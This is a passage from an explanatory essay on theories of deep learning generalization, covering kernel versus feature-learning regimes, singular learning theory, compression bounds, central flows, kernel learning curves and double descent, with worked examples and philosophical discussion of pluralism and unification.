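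The kernel account and the feature-learning account therefore do not contradict each other about this model. Anyone who knows α can work out which solution training will reach, and both sides would accept the answer. They disagree only about which regime real networks occupy.

### The regime of real networks

Woodworth and colleagues looked for the same transition in ordinary networks by multiplying the usual random starting weights by α. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 neurons on the handwritten digits in MNIST, and every run reached 100% training accuracy. Test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more. A network whose random hidden layer stayed frozen, so that it could not learn features, had an error of 2.7%. The large-α networks did little better than this, which is good evidence that the extra accuracy of the small-α networks on this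 task comes from outside the kernel regime. An image network with a more realistic architecture behaved similarly on CIFAR-10.

The standard starting scale, α = 1, lay near the edge of the kernel regime in all of their experiments. They suggest this is because smaller weights can improve generalization, but networks that start very close to zero train slowly, since the gradient vanishes at zero. If they are right, real networks sit between the two limits and neither describes them exactly.

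Width also affects the regime. In a model that approximates a table of numbers by a product of two matrices, the regime depends on σ√k, where σ is the size of the initial outputs and k is the width. Woodworth and colleagues trained such a model on 60 of the 100 entries of a 10-by-10 table with a very simple pattern. Training recovered the missing entries when σ√k was well below 1, but left them at their initial values when it was well above 1, as expected in the kernel regime, where correcting one entry does not affect the others. A wide network can therefore be in the kernel regime even when its initial outputs are small, so a researcher has to know both the width and the scale of the initial outputs to say which theory applies.

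Depth affects how small α must be for the network's solution to come close to the sparse L1 one. A two-layer diagonal network may need an exponentially small α, whereas a much more moderate α is enough with three or more layers.

### Bridges between the theories

The kernel limit is a special case of implicit bias, which a substitution in the minimum-norm solution for linear regression, w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, makes plain. Put the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) in place of each example x, and the change in the parameters in place of the weights. Writing Φ for the matrix whose rows are these gradients, and assuming an initial output of zero, the change is Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹Y. The output at a new input x is the inner product of this change with ∇f(x; θ₀), which equals

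K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

This is the kernel regression formula. It gives the exact fit that requires the smallest change in the parameters. In terms of functions, gradient flow reaches the exact fit closest to the initial function, where the kernel defines the distance.

Any success of the kernel formula also supports implicit bias, but a failure counts only against the kernel limit, because the training procedure may have a different bias, such as the L1 bias of the diagonal network. Implicit bias is therefore harder to refute, but it is also less informative unless someone specifies which quantity training keeps small.

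*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) provides a second link, between compression and singular learning theory, by constructing a two-part code whose length depends on the learning coefficient λ. The sender and receiver share the network's architecture and agree on a finite list of probability distributions, chosen so that every distribution the network can compute is within a small tolerance ε of one on the list. The first part of the message identifies one entry.

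The length of the codeword for an entry is the logarithm of a ratio, the total volume of parameter space divided by the volume of settings that come within ε of that entry. Distributions that many parameter settings produce get short codewords. With ε set to about 1/n for n examples, the volume of those settings is about n^(−λ), so the codeword has a length of about λ log n. Compared with an ideal code based on the true distribution, the whole message is longer by

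λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder

The multiplicity m is a whole number that gives a finer measure of how the good settings fit together. It is unrelated to the number of neurons. With a million examples, and ignoring the bounded remainder, a two-parameter model with no redundancy would need log₂ n, or about 20 bits. The model f(x) = abx also has two parameters, but it needs fewer bits. If the true slope is 3, then λ is ½ and m is 1, so it needs about 10 bits. If the true slope is 0, the good settings form a cross, where a or b is zero. Then λ is still ½ but m is 2, so the model needs about 4 fewer bits than when the slope is 3.

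Since λ log n is also the complexity term in the free energy, the theorem removes much of the apparent conflict between the two accounts. It also partly answers the objection by Sterkenburg and colleagues that description length depends on the encoding, because here the architecture determines the encoding. That choice is reasonable, but a different architecture would rank the same functions differently. The theorem also assumes independent examples and a true distribution that the network can represent exactly, neither of which is realistic for text.

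Urdshals and colleagues also derived a less formal rule for compressing a network by rounding its weights. The number of bits per weight should be about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε), where λ is the local learning coefficient, d is the number of weights and ε is the tolerated rise in loss. They tested the connection on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many points in training. For each saved copy, they found the fewest evenly spaced values to which they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. They estimated the local learning coefficient separately, by moving the parameters randomly around their trained values and recording the average rise in loss.

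Saved copies with a larger estimated coefficient needed finer rounding, and straight lines fitted the relation closely over a large part of training (R² = 0.98). This is encouraging because the two measurements use quite different procedures. But the evidence is weaker than the R² suggests, because both quantities rise during training, so a shared trend could produce some of the correlation, and the fits leave out some of the saved copies. The paper also describes the relation as linear in bits in one place and linear in the number of values in another, though the rule implies that it is linear in bits. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to their settings and probably differ from the true coefficients.

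This link between geometry and description length does not explain why training would find a region with a small λ. Flat minima may provide another link between the two, but this is disputed.

### A posterior and a training trajectory

A conflict remains between the path that gradient descent follows and the posterior that singular learning theory describes. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, present a process that connects them. Langevin dynamics adds random noise ξ to gradient flow:

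dθ/dt = −η ∇L + √(2Tη) ξ(t)

As time goes to infinity, the probability of finding the parameters at θ becomes proportional to e^(−L(θ)/T), wherever they started. If L is a squared loss plus a penalty on large weights, this distribution is a Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian prior. Without the noise, the parameters follow a single path whose endpoint depends on where they started. In the diagonal network, gradient flow from a given α leads to one point on the line β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, while a posterior spreads its probability along the whole line, in proportions that depend on the prior.

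The difference remains in infinitely wide networks, where both calculations have exact answers. Ringel and colleagues explain that the outputs of a very wide network with random weights follow a Gaussian distribution, whose covariance defines a kernel. Bayesian updating leads to regression with this kernel, while gradient flow leads to regression with the neural tangent kernel, which differs because it also includes the effect of changing the hidden weights.

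Suppose a ReLU network with one very wide hidden layer, standard Gaussian weights, no bias terms and the 1/√m scaling is trained on a single input of length 1, with label 1. A second input also has length 1 and is at right angles to the first. The covariance kernel is 1/2 between the training input and itself and 1/(2π), or 0.16, between the two inputs. The posterior's average output at the second input is the ratio of the second number to the first, 0.32. The tangent kernel is also 0.16 between the two inputs, but it is 1 between the training input and itself, so gradient flow gives an average output of 0.16 over random starts.

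All three conditions for rivalry hold in this example. The network, the data and the distribution of initial weights are the same, both calculations predict the network's output, and one prediction is twice the other. The example refutes the claim that gradient flow always reproduces the posterior. Singular learning theory needs an assumption of this kind to explain ordinary training, but its theorems about the posterior do not depend on it. Measuring the local learning coefficient of a trained network does not depend on it either, so the link to compression is unaffected.

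Real training uses noisy gradients and a limited number of steps, so it lies somewhere between gradient flow and a Langevin process run to equilibrium. Ringel and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters may drift slowly through the region of near-zero loss and so fail to reach the posterior in a reasonable time. They also report that in practice a network's outputs settle about as fast as its loss, and that the posterior gives accurate predictions for networks trained on the full dataset at low learning rates. Those conditions favour the Bayesian description, so direct experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent also samples from the posterior.

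### Complementary theories and scientific pluralism

Simon and colleagues call the main perspectives on deep learning "essentially all complementary" because each leaves a gap that a study of training could fill. The statistical perspective attributes generalization to a preference for simple functions, but it remains unclear how training produces that preference. A compression account needs an explanation of how the architecture and the training process carry out the compression. Simon and colleagues see singular learning theory as pursuing the same goal as their own learning mechanics with different tools.

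This is a sound argument for cooperation between researchers. It does not show that the theories are compatible, because two contradictory theories could both benefit from a better account of training. The claim is also easier to accept for people who already think training is the fundamental subject.

Scientific pluralism gives a more general reason to keep several theories. Ross (2025), in a doctoral thesis, describes pluralists as looking for a middle way between relativism and the view that there is only one correct approach to a phenomenon. They regard plurality as part of what makes science successful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism*, the literature has shifted from contrasting pluralism with monism to debating different versions of pluralism. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell, who defends one version, appeals in *The landscape of integrative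 pluralism* (2023) to the idea that any representation captures only part of its subject. The kernel limit is partial in this way because it leaves out the movement of features, and the mean-field limit because it replaces individual neurons with a smooth population.

Because each theory is partial, both can be useful, whether or not they agree where they overlap. Longino and the philosopher Hasok Chang both distinguish approaches that merely differ from approaches that conflict, but Ross argues that neither draws the distinction firmly. For neural networks, the three conditions for rivalry help to draw it, at least where the regimes are well defined.

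Scientists can make progress with models that do conflict, as they have in studying the atomic nucleus. The liquid-drop model treats the nucleus as a liquid with a volume energy and a surface energy, while the shell model emphasises the orbits of individual protons and neutrons, as Berkeley Lab explains. Treating the nucleus as a charged drop led to a theoretical description of nuclear fission, according to Heyde (2013). But the drop model cannot explain properties such as spin, as the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Shell model* points out. It also does not account for the "magic numbers" of protons or neutrons, such as 2, 8, 20 and 28, at which nuclei are unusually stable, and which were a major clue to the shell model.

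Particles in a liquid constantly disturb their neighbours, but in the shell model they move almost independently, so the two descriptions can't both be literally true of the same nucleus. The philosopher Margaret Morrison, in *One phenomenon, many models*, treated the nuclear models as inconsistent and took this as a sign that physicists lacked a real theoretical understanding of the nucleus. *Models of the Nucleus* argues more mildly that the models conflict about what the nucleus is made of but agree about its processes, and that experiments support only the inferences about processes.

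The relation between the kernel and mean-field limits is better understood than the relation between the nuclear models. Researchers know how the choice of scale leads from one regime to the other, so they can explain why each limit works where it does. The two limits can also be compatible in the sense used in *Models of the Nucleus*, since a lazy network and a feature-learning network can both fit the same training data. That compatibility would not extend to new inputs, where the diagonal network's two limits give different outputs.

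### Protection from refutation

Calling theories complementary can protect them from refutation. If the kernel limit predicts the wrong test error for a network, its defenders can reply that the network was not in the kernel regime. They may be right, but if the wrong prediction is their only evidence, no result can refute the kernel limit, because the regime is then defined as whichever networks the theory fits. In Lakatos's terms, the regime becomes part of the protective belt, the assumptions that can be adjusted to save a theory's core.

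Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, similarly complains that theorems in idealized limits rarely lead to observable predictions for real models, so experiments cannot falsify them. Diaz-Rodriguez asks researchers to state where an idea should apply, name at least one way it could fail, and make it specific enough for data to contradict. The kernel limit can meet these requirements. Early in training, a wide network's outputs should stay close to those of its linear approximation, and the agreement should improve with width and weaken as the features change.

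Researchers also need to test whether a network is in the kernel regime without relying on whether the kernel theory's predictions are correct. In their smaller experiments, Woodworth and colleagues did this by comparing the gradients that define the tangent kernel before and after training. If those gradients have hardly changed and the kernel formula still gives the wrong outputs, the theory has failed in the regime it is meant to describe.

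Such tests are harder to devise for the other accounts. If nobody finds a short description of a network that generalizes well, a supporter of the compression account can always answer that a shorter one exists. If an estimated learning coefficient doesn't match the prediction of singular learning theory, a supporter can blame the estimator's settings, which do affect the result.

Implicit bias can be tested once the quantity that training keeps small is specified. In linear regression, gradient descent ends at the exact fit whose weights lie closest to the starting weights. Woodworth and colleagues showed that the same rule is false in general for the diagonal network, although it gives the right answer in the limits of large and small initialization scale α. With α = 0.1 and the single training input (1, 2) with label 2, gradient flow gives an output of 0.097 at the input (1, 0), whereas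 the exact fit with the closest weights gives 0.028.

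## How closely each theory's numbers match trained networks

Once researchers agree that a network lies within a theory's regime, they can compare the theory's predictions with what the network does. The word "accurate" covers several different achievements here. From weakest to strongest, a theory can match:

- The direction of a trend, for example that test error falls as the training set grows.
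- The exponent. Test error often falls roughly as n^(−b) for n training examples, and a theory can give the right b while being wrong about the error at every n.
- The numerical value, such as a test error of 20% with 10,000 examples.
- The learned function, meaning the network's output on each individual input.

Matching numbers do not guarantee that the learned functions match. For example, two image classifiers can both classify 80% of test images correctly but misclassify entirely different images.

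Theorists often check a formula against the idealized system it describes, such as kernel regression run on a computer, which tests the mathematics and its approximations. A harder test is to compare the formula with a network trained the way practitioners train them, with finite width, large steps, random batches and weight decay. Success on the idealized system is evidence about such networks only if the system resembles them.

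### Learning curves in the kernel limit

A learning curve plots test error against the number of training examples. In the kernel limit, training becomes kernel regression. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) derives a learning curve for any kernel and any data distribution, using the replica method from statistical physics to average over the random choice of training examples.

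Their formula needs two ingredients. The first is the set of the kernel's eigenvalues μᵢ, each of which belongs to a pattern over all possible inputs. The other is the target function's squared component vᵢ² along each pattern. For labels without noise and an exact fit, the average test error is

E = Σ vᵢ² (1 − ℓᵢ)² / (1 − Σ ℓᵢ²/n), with ℓᵢ = nμᵢ/(κ + nμᵢ)

The number ℓᵢ is the fraction of pattern i that the kernel learns, on average, from n examples. The constant κ takes whatever value makes these fractions add up to n. Each example therefore adds the equivalent of one fully learned pattern, and most of this learning goes to patterns with large eigenvalues.

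Suppose that ten patterns have eigenvalue 1 and a thousand have eigenvalue 0.001. With 100 examples, κ is about 1.01, so the kernel learns 99% of each large pattern and 9% of each small one. If the target function consists only of large patterns, the predicted error is about 0.01% of the error from always answering zero. If it consists only of small patterns, the figure is 101%, so the kernel does slightly worse than always answering zero. Canatar and colleagues call the match between the target and the large patterns task-model alignment.

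The formula's predicted error closely matched measurements for the tangent kernel of a two-layer network on two MNIST tasks, telling 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s. The kernel's eigenvalues were very similar for both tasks, but the labels of the 0s and 1s lay more along the patterns with large eigenvalues, and the measured error fell faster for them. The formula also closely matched measurements for a different kernel on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including a peak in the error that appears when the labels contain noise. Its derivation assumes a very large number of examples, but it described the average error well even for a few.

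To use the formula, Canatar and colleagues had to compute the kernel's eigenvalues numerically from the images. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) found a shortcut for kernels that do not change when all inputs rotate together, which include the tangent kernels of fully connected networks. The shortcut estimates the eigenvalues from the variances γ₁, γ₂ and so on of the images along the directions in which they vary most. With coordinates measured along these directions, a pattern that multiplies the first two coordinates has an eigenvalue of about c₂γ₁γ₂, and one that squares the first coordinate has an eigenvalue of about c₂γ₁², where c₂ depends on the kernel and on the typical length of an input.

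Karkada and colleagues proved this rule for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. In other cases, they treated it as a claim that experiments could falsify. It held well on CIFAR-5m (about five million synthetic pictures in the style of CIFAR-10), on photographs of house numbers and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used the rule to predict test error without building the kernel's matrix. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, they also predicted how many examples the kernel would need, including the constant factor. Predicting the curve for real labels still requires labelled examples, which they used to estimate the target's components.

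The shortcut breaks down when the kernel is too narrow for the data or, for some kernels, including the tangent kernel of ReLU networks, when the data vary in only a few directions. Agreement got worse from CIFAR to house numbers to MNIST to tabular data, because simpler datasets look less Gaussian. It is encouraging that the theory works best on the more complex images, but it describes only kernel regression.

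### Kernel predictions and trained networks

Karkada and colleagues made one comparison with networks that learn features, training three-layer ReLU networks on one polynomial at a time. They measured training time as the number of steps needed to reach a squared error of 0.1, multiplied by the learning rate. The networks learned the polynomials in the order that the kernel eigenvalues predict, but training time grew as the inverse square root of the eigenvalue, whereas in the kernel limit it would grow as the inverse. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about 10 times as long to learn, instead of 100 times.

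Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, compared the kernel's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of networks of the same architecture. Two of the architectures are convolutional, which means that they slide the same small filters across the image. One flattens the result into a long list before the final layer, and the other averages it over all positions. The networks in this comparison used a small learning rate, a squared loss and no weight decay, which keeps them close to the theory's assumptions:

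| Architecture | One trained network | Average of 64 networks | Neural tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.82% | about 58% | 58.05% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 56.68% | about 67% | 66.64% |
| Convolutional, averaged over positions | 80.26% | about 84% | 76.97% |

For the fully connected and the flattened networks, the kernel was about 10 percentage points more accurate than a single trained network. Averaging the outputs of 64 networks with different random starts removed the gap, so most of it came from the randomness of the initial weights, which the kernel's average prediction leaves out. The convolutional network that averages over positions was more accurate than its kernel even as a single network. It is also the most accurate of the three networks, and so the closest to what a practitioner would choose.

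The match got worse when Lee and colleagues added ordinary training practices. With weight decay, a large learning rate and early stopping together, the accuracy of a flattened convolutional network rose from 60.73% to 77.47%, while its kernel stayed at 66.78%. This network scales its weights differently from the one in the table. The kernel theorems do not cover such training. Even when their accuracies agree, the kernel and the networks may not get the same images right.

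Accuracy at a single training-set size can mislead, because the order of two models can flip as the data grow. For this reason Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared exponents. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m and fitted a power law to its test error. They did the same for its infinite-width kernel and for the kernel of the finite network at initialization:

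| Model | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | about 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | about 26 times as much |
| Finite network's kernel at initialization | 0.185 | about 42 times as much |

The difference remained when width, learning rate and optimizer changed. Networks of width 16 and 1,024 had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, and learning rates three times higher and ten times lower gave 0.333 and 0.262. A gap in the exponent is more serious than a gap in accuracy because its effect grows with the dataset.

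The kernel theorems are still correct, and Vyas and colleagues observed networks approaching the infinite-width limit. With 4,000 training examples, widening the network first lowered its test error and then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. They explain that the theorems apply when the width is far larger than the number of examples, while practical widths are far smaller. Their evidence comes from two-class problems on small images, and they claim only that such gaps occur in some realistic settings.

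The test loss of large language models also falls as a power law with data, computation and network size. According to Simon and colleagues, no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents of these power laws from the data and the architecture. None of the five accounts therefore matches the exponents of real networks across a broad range of settings.

### Agreement across widths in feature-learning networks

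In the mean-field limit and its extension to deeper networks, all sufficiently wide networks should learn the same function. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested this by training networks of many widths with the mean-field scaling. They mostly used each training example only once. The width at which the loss curves nearly coincided depended on the difficulty of the task:

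| Task | Training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m | One pass through 5 million images | 128 |
| ImageNet | Four passes, with randomly altered copies of the images | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (text from Wikipedia) | One pass | about 4,000 |

These widths are realistic, since the language model GPT-3 has a width of up to 12,288. As the networks grew wider, their outputs on individual test images also converged, as did the similarities between their hidden-layer representations of different inputs. On CIFAR-5m, networks of different widths showed the same short-term fluctuations in the loss early in training.

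Vyas and colleagues found that networks close to those practitioners train learn similar functions at different widths. They used the widest network they trained as a stand-in for the infinite-width limit, which they did not calculate. Their experiments are good evidence that a feature-learning limit describes real networks, but do not show that a theorist could calculate such a network's test error from the mean-field equations.

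On ImageNet and text, however, narrow networks fell behind wide ones as training went on. Averaging many narrow networks did not make up the difference, so random starting weights were not the main cause. Averaging had made up the difference when fully connected networks were compared with their kernel. When Vyas and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 200,000 images, the loss on those images always depended on width, although performance on new images became independent of it.

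Results like these encourage belief in what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to models of infinite size. On this view, increasing width and depth is like solving a heat-flow equation on a finer grid, which brings the answer closer to the true solution. A smaller network saves computation but usually performs worse. Simon and colleagues say that finding a general benefit of finite size that nobody could obtain in any other way would falsify the hypothesis.

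The 2022 finding that very wide networks did worse than moderately wide ones does not meet the condition for a counterexample, because those networks used the kernel scaling, and switching to the mean-field scaling could give the same benefit as limiting the width. The phrase "in any other way" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a defender can always propose another way of getting the benefit. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise.

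The hypothesis may also extend to the learning rate, in which case gradient descent approximates a process with infinitely small steps. This case is harder because the step size changes the path training takes.

### The edge of stability and central flows

Proofs about implicit bias often assume gradient flow, in which steps are infinitely small. Larger steps can make gradient descent diverge, even on the simple loss L(x) = ½Sx², whose sharpness is S. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, a sharpness of 190 gives a factor of −0.9, so x changes sign at every step and shrinks in magnitude. A sharpness of 210 gives −1.1, so the magnitude of x grows without limit. The boundary is a sharpness of 2/η, which is 200 here.

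When researchers train neural networks by gradient descent on the full dataset, the sharpness typically rises to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays close to that value. This regime is called the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes one such run as typical. In it, an image network trained with η = 0.01 reached a sharpness of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the loss rose. Then the sharpness dropped below 200 and the oscillations died down. Similar episodes recurred for the rest of training, while the loss fell in the long run.

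A quadratic loss cannot explain the drop, because its sharpness never changes. The explanation comes from the next term in the expansion of the loss. Suppose the weights swing a distance x to either side of a midpoint w along the sharpest direction. Averaged over both sides, the gradient is

∇L(w) + ½x² ∇S(w)

The second term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and the push gets stronger as the swings grow. The instability therefore corrects itself.

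Cohen and colleagues used this result to describe the average path, which they call the central flow. When only one direction is unstable, it follows

dw/dt = −η (∇L + ½σ² ∇S)

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. While the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation is ordinary gradient flow. At the threshold, σ² takes exactly the value that stops the sharpness from rising further, which is −2 ∇L·∇S / |∇S|². The equation has no constant to fit. The swings add about σ²/η to the average loss, which is why the measured loss can go up for a while even though the loss along the central flow always falls.

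Cohen and colleagues compared central flows with real training runs on several practical architectures, and report that the flows predict the long-term path of the weights and the smoothed loss curve with high numerical accuracy. Gradient flow and an older correction to it that penalises large gradients both take a different path once training reaches the edge of stability. Central flows are probably the closest quantitative match to realistic networks among predictions from the study of implicit bias. They also counter a possible objection to the Discretization Hypothesis, that large steps steer training towards lower sharpness. A continuous equation with an added sharpness term does the same, so the effect does not require large steps.

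The experiments on the central flow used the full dataset at every step, whereas practitioners use random batches. A researcher can calculate the central flow only by following the actual network's gradient and sharpness on the actual data throughout training, not from a few summary statistics. Cohen and colleagues leave open why sharpness rises in the first place. The central flow predicts the path of training but not the test error, and Simon and colleagues say it is still an open question how sharpness affects generalization.

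*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that the original derivation of the central flow was heuristic, and identifies a regime in which the flow is the formal limit of gradient descent. *Edge Flow* (2026) presents a model that keeps the oscillations. On a small convolutional network trained on 1,000 images, its predicted loss curve coincided with the central flow's. The central flow gave the moving average of the squared gradient, while the new model also reproduced the oscillations around it.

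*Rod Flow* (2026) gives an example, the loss √(1 + x²y²), where the average path differs from the actual one. The paper's model tracks gradient descent precisely, while the central flow stays on the curve where the sharpness equals 2/η. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) derives equations for the average and variance of the weights under stochastic gradient descent. When each step uses the full dataset, the steady state of these equations gives the size of the swings that the central flow imposes.

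### Estimates of the local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory depends on the local learning coefficient λ, which researchers have to estimate for any realistic network. The usual method relies on a theorem of Watanabe's. A computer moves the parameters at random near their trained values so that a setting with loss L comes up with probability proportional to e^(−nL/log n). Then

λ ≈ (n/log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained setting)

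If many directions around the trained setting are flat, random movement raises the loss only a little, and the estimate is low.

Deep linear networks are a natural test for this method. They multiply the input by several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, and their λ can be worked out exactly. The smallest example is f(x) = abx, for which λ is ½ whether the true slope is 3 or 0. Suppose that the loss is the squared error in the slope and that the random sampling is perfect. With a true slope of 3 and many examples, the estimate is very close to 0.50. With a true slope of 0, and a and b ranging evenly between −1 and 1, it is approximately

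½ − 1/(log(n/log n) + 1.96)

For a million examples this gives 0.42, which is 16% too low. The error shrinks so slowly that a trillion examples would still give only 0.46. The error arises because the loss is unusually flat at the centre of the cross that the good settings form. The estimator therefore recovers the known value where the good settings form a smooth curve but is biased where they cross. Watanabe developed the theory for cases that include such crossings.

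In large models the sampling is imperfect, because the sampler takes a limited number of noisy steps through a space with up to billions of dimensions. The researcher also chooses the size of the steps and how strongly to hold the parameters near their trained values. The formula assumes that training has reached a local minimum, which is rarely true of large models. It multiplies differences in loss by n/log n, which is about 72,000 for a million examples. If the sampler finds a nearby region where the loss is 0.001 lower than the trained network's, the estimate comes out about 72 too low. Nobody knows the exact λ of a large language model, so researchers can't check the estimate against a true value.

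Comparisons between estimates of λ are more trustworthy than their absolute values, because a bias that is similar for two saved copies of a network largely cancels. The study of the Pythia models by Urdshals and colleagues is therefore still useful. But singular learning theory predicts an expected excess error on new data of about λ/n, which depends on the absolute value. Current estimates for large models can support claims about trends but are not accurate enough to test this prediction.

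### Numbers from the compression account

The compression account gives no number until someone chooses a code and uses it to describe a trained network. By the counting argument, a 10,000-bit description limits the test error on CIFAR-10 to about 14%, close to the 14.25% that the small Inception network reached with true labels. But that description would have only one bit for every 165 of the network's parameters. Doubling its length would raise the limit to about 28%.

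An upper limit of 28% would be consistent with a measured error of 14.25% but would not predict it, because any error below 28% would also be consistent with the limit. Such a limit is useful as a guarantee but is a weak test of accuracy. Limits for several networks could still show a trend if networks with shorter descriptions also had lower test errors.

Urdshals and colleagues built a code from the learning coefficient, but their theorem doesn't determine the code's length for a particular dataset because it includes a bounded remainder of unstated size. Their rule for rounding weights is closer to a prediction that experiments can check, although the Pythia results support only the trend it predicts.

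## Scope and unification

A formula can match experiments closely and still apply to very few networks. Scope is the range of cases that a theory covers. For neural networks it has several dimensions:

- Regimes: the widths, depths, amounts of data and optimizers for which the theory holds. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates.
- Phenomena: the effects that the theory explains, such as the order in which a network learns the parts of a task.
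- Measured quantities: what the theory gives values for, such as the test error, the output on one image or the path of the weights.

A theory can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. The kernel limit holds only for extremely wide networks, but in that case it gives the output for every input at every moment of training. The counting argument behind the compression account holds for any architecture and optimizer, but it gives only an upper bound on the error.

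Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, require an explanation of generalization to apply broadly. Networks generalize with many nonlinearities, losses, tasks and training schedules, so the explanation should not depend on a special property of one setting, such as the rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons. It should also account, in the same terms, for why a network generalizes from real labels and memorizes random ones. They judge that the kernel limit falls short because it applies to idealized networks.

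Their own proposal is that gradient descent generalizes when the gradients of different training examples point in similar directions. They illustrate it with a linear model that has six inputs and is trained on four examples. Each example has one private input that is zero in all the others. In the "real" dataset, the examples also share a sixth input that carries the label. The four examples' gradients add up along the shared input, so its weight grows four times as fast as each private weight. Trained from zero, the model ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared input and 0.2 on each private one, and it outputs −0.8 for a fifth example whose label is −1. In the "random" dataset, which lacks the shared input, the model also fits all four examples but outputs 0 for the fifth.

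These final weights are also the smallest that fit the data exactly, so gradient alignment and implicit bias give the same answer here. Chatterjee and Zielinski tested their proposal only on image data, and they leave out networks too small to fit their training data. The breadth requirement assumes that good generalization has the same cause in all these settings, which nobody has established.

### What unification adds to scope

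A theory could cover many phenomena by making a separate assumption for each, but to unify them it must connect them. The philosopher Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena that people have to accept without explanation. The kinetic theory of gases, for example, derives several gas laws from the motion of molecules.

Philip Kitcher objected in 1981 that Friedman had no workable way of counting independent phenomena, and he counted patterns of argument instead. On his account, a theory unifies phenomena if scientists can derive many conclusions from a few stringent patterns, meaning patterns that do not fit every possible conclusion. The pattern "God wants it, and whatever God wants happens" fits any conclusion, so it does not unify phenomena.

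Wayne Myrvold gave a Bayesian account in 2003, on which a theory unifies two phenomena when it makes one informative about the other. The information that q carries about p is

I(p, q) = log₂ [P(p given q) / P(p)]

and the degree to which a theory unifies them is the value of I on the assumption that the theory is true, minus its value without that assumption. Suppose that p and q each have probability 1/4 and are independent, but that according to the theory they always occur together, still with probability 1/4. The information rises from 0 to log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Observing p alone does not support the theory, nor does observing q alone, but observing both makes the theory four times as probable relative to its starting probability.

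### Double descent

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a pattern they named double descent. As a model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the model first becomes able to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. They reported the pattern in neural networks, linear models with random features and ensembles of decision trees.

Linear regression shows how the peak arises. Take 100 training examples, p independent Gaussian features with variance 1, and labels with noise of variance σ². With fewer features than examples, the noise adds an average of σ²p/(99 − p) to the test error. With more, gradient descent from zero reaches the smallest exact fit, and the noise adds 100σ²/(p − 101):

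| Features p | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error added by noise, in units of σ² | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

With 100 features there is only one exact fit, and reproducing the noise usually takes very large weights. With 1,000 features there are infinitely many exact fits, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly over all 1,000 weights. It also shrinks the signal, keeping on average a tenth of each true weight. A large model therefore outperforms a small one only under further conditions, for example if the extra features carry information about the label.

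The kernel learning-curve formula also gives a peak in error. Label noise adds σ²γ/(1 − γ) to the error, where γ is the sum of the squared learned fractions ℓᵢ² divided by the number of examples. If ten patterns have eigenvalue 1 and a thousand have eigenvalue 0.00001, the noise adds about 1.0σ² with 5 examples, 15σ² with 10 and 0.2σ² with 100. The peak occurs when there are just enough examples to learn the ten patterns with large eigenvalues.

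The same eigenvalues set the speed of training, so the kernel learns the ten large patterns 100,000 times as fast as the others. Someone who measured only these speeds, on a large dataset, could calculate the eigenvalues up to a common factor and use them to predict the peak at ten examples. Without the theory, the speed of learning gives no reason to expect a peak there. By Myrvold's test, the formula unifies learning curves, the order of learning and double descent. It does not cover feature learning, because the kernel stays fixed. The connection also weakens in networks that learn features. Karkada and colleagues found that these networks learned polynomials in the predicted order, but that training time depended on the eigenvalue in a different way.

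### Effects that deep networks share with kernel machines

A year before the work on double descent, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) drew a similar parallel between kernel machines and neural networks, and took from it the general lesson in their paper's title, *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*. They trained kernel machines, which combine a fixed kernel with adjustable coefficients, until the machines fitted the training labels exactly. On six real and two synthetic datasets, the machines did well on new data, even when many training labels were wrong. Machines with a Laplacian kernel needed only about twice as many passes through the data to fit random labels as to fit the true ones, compared with about three times as many for ReLU networks.

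Kernel machines have no learned hidden layers. Belkin and colleagues therefore concluded that "deep network structure, as such, is unlikely to play a significant role" in the success of models that fit their training data exactly.

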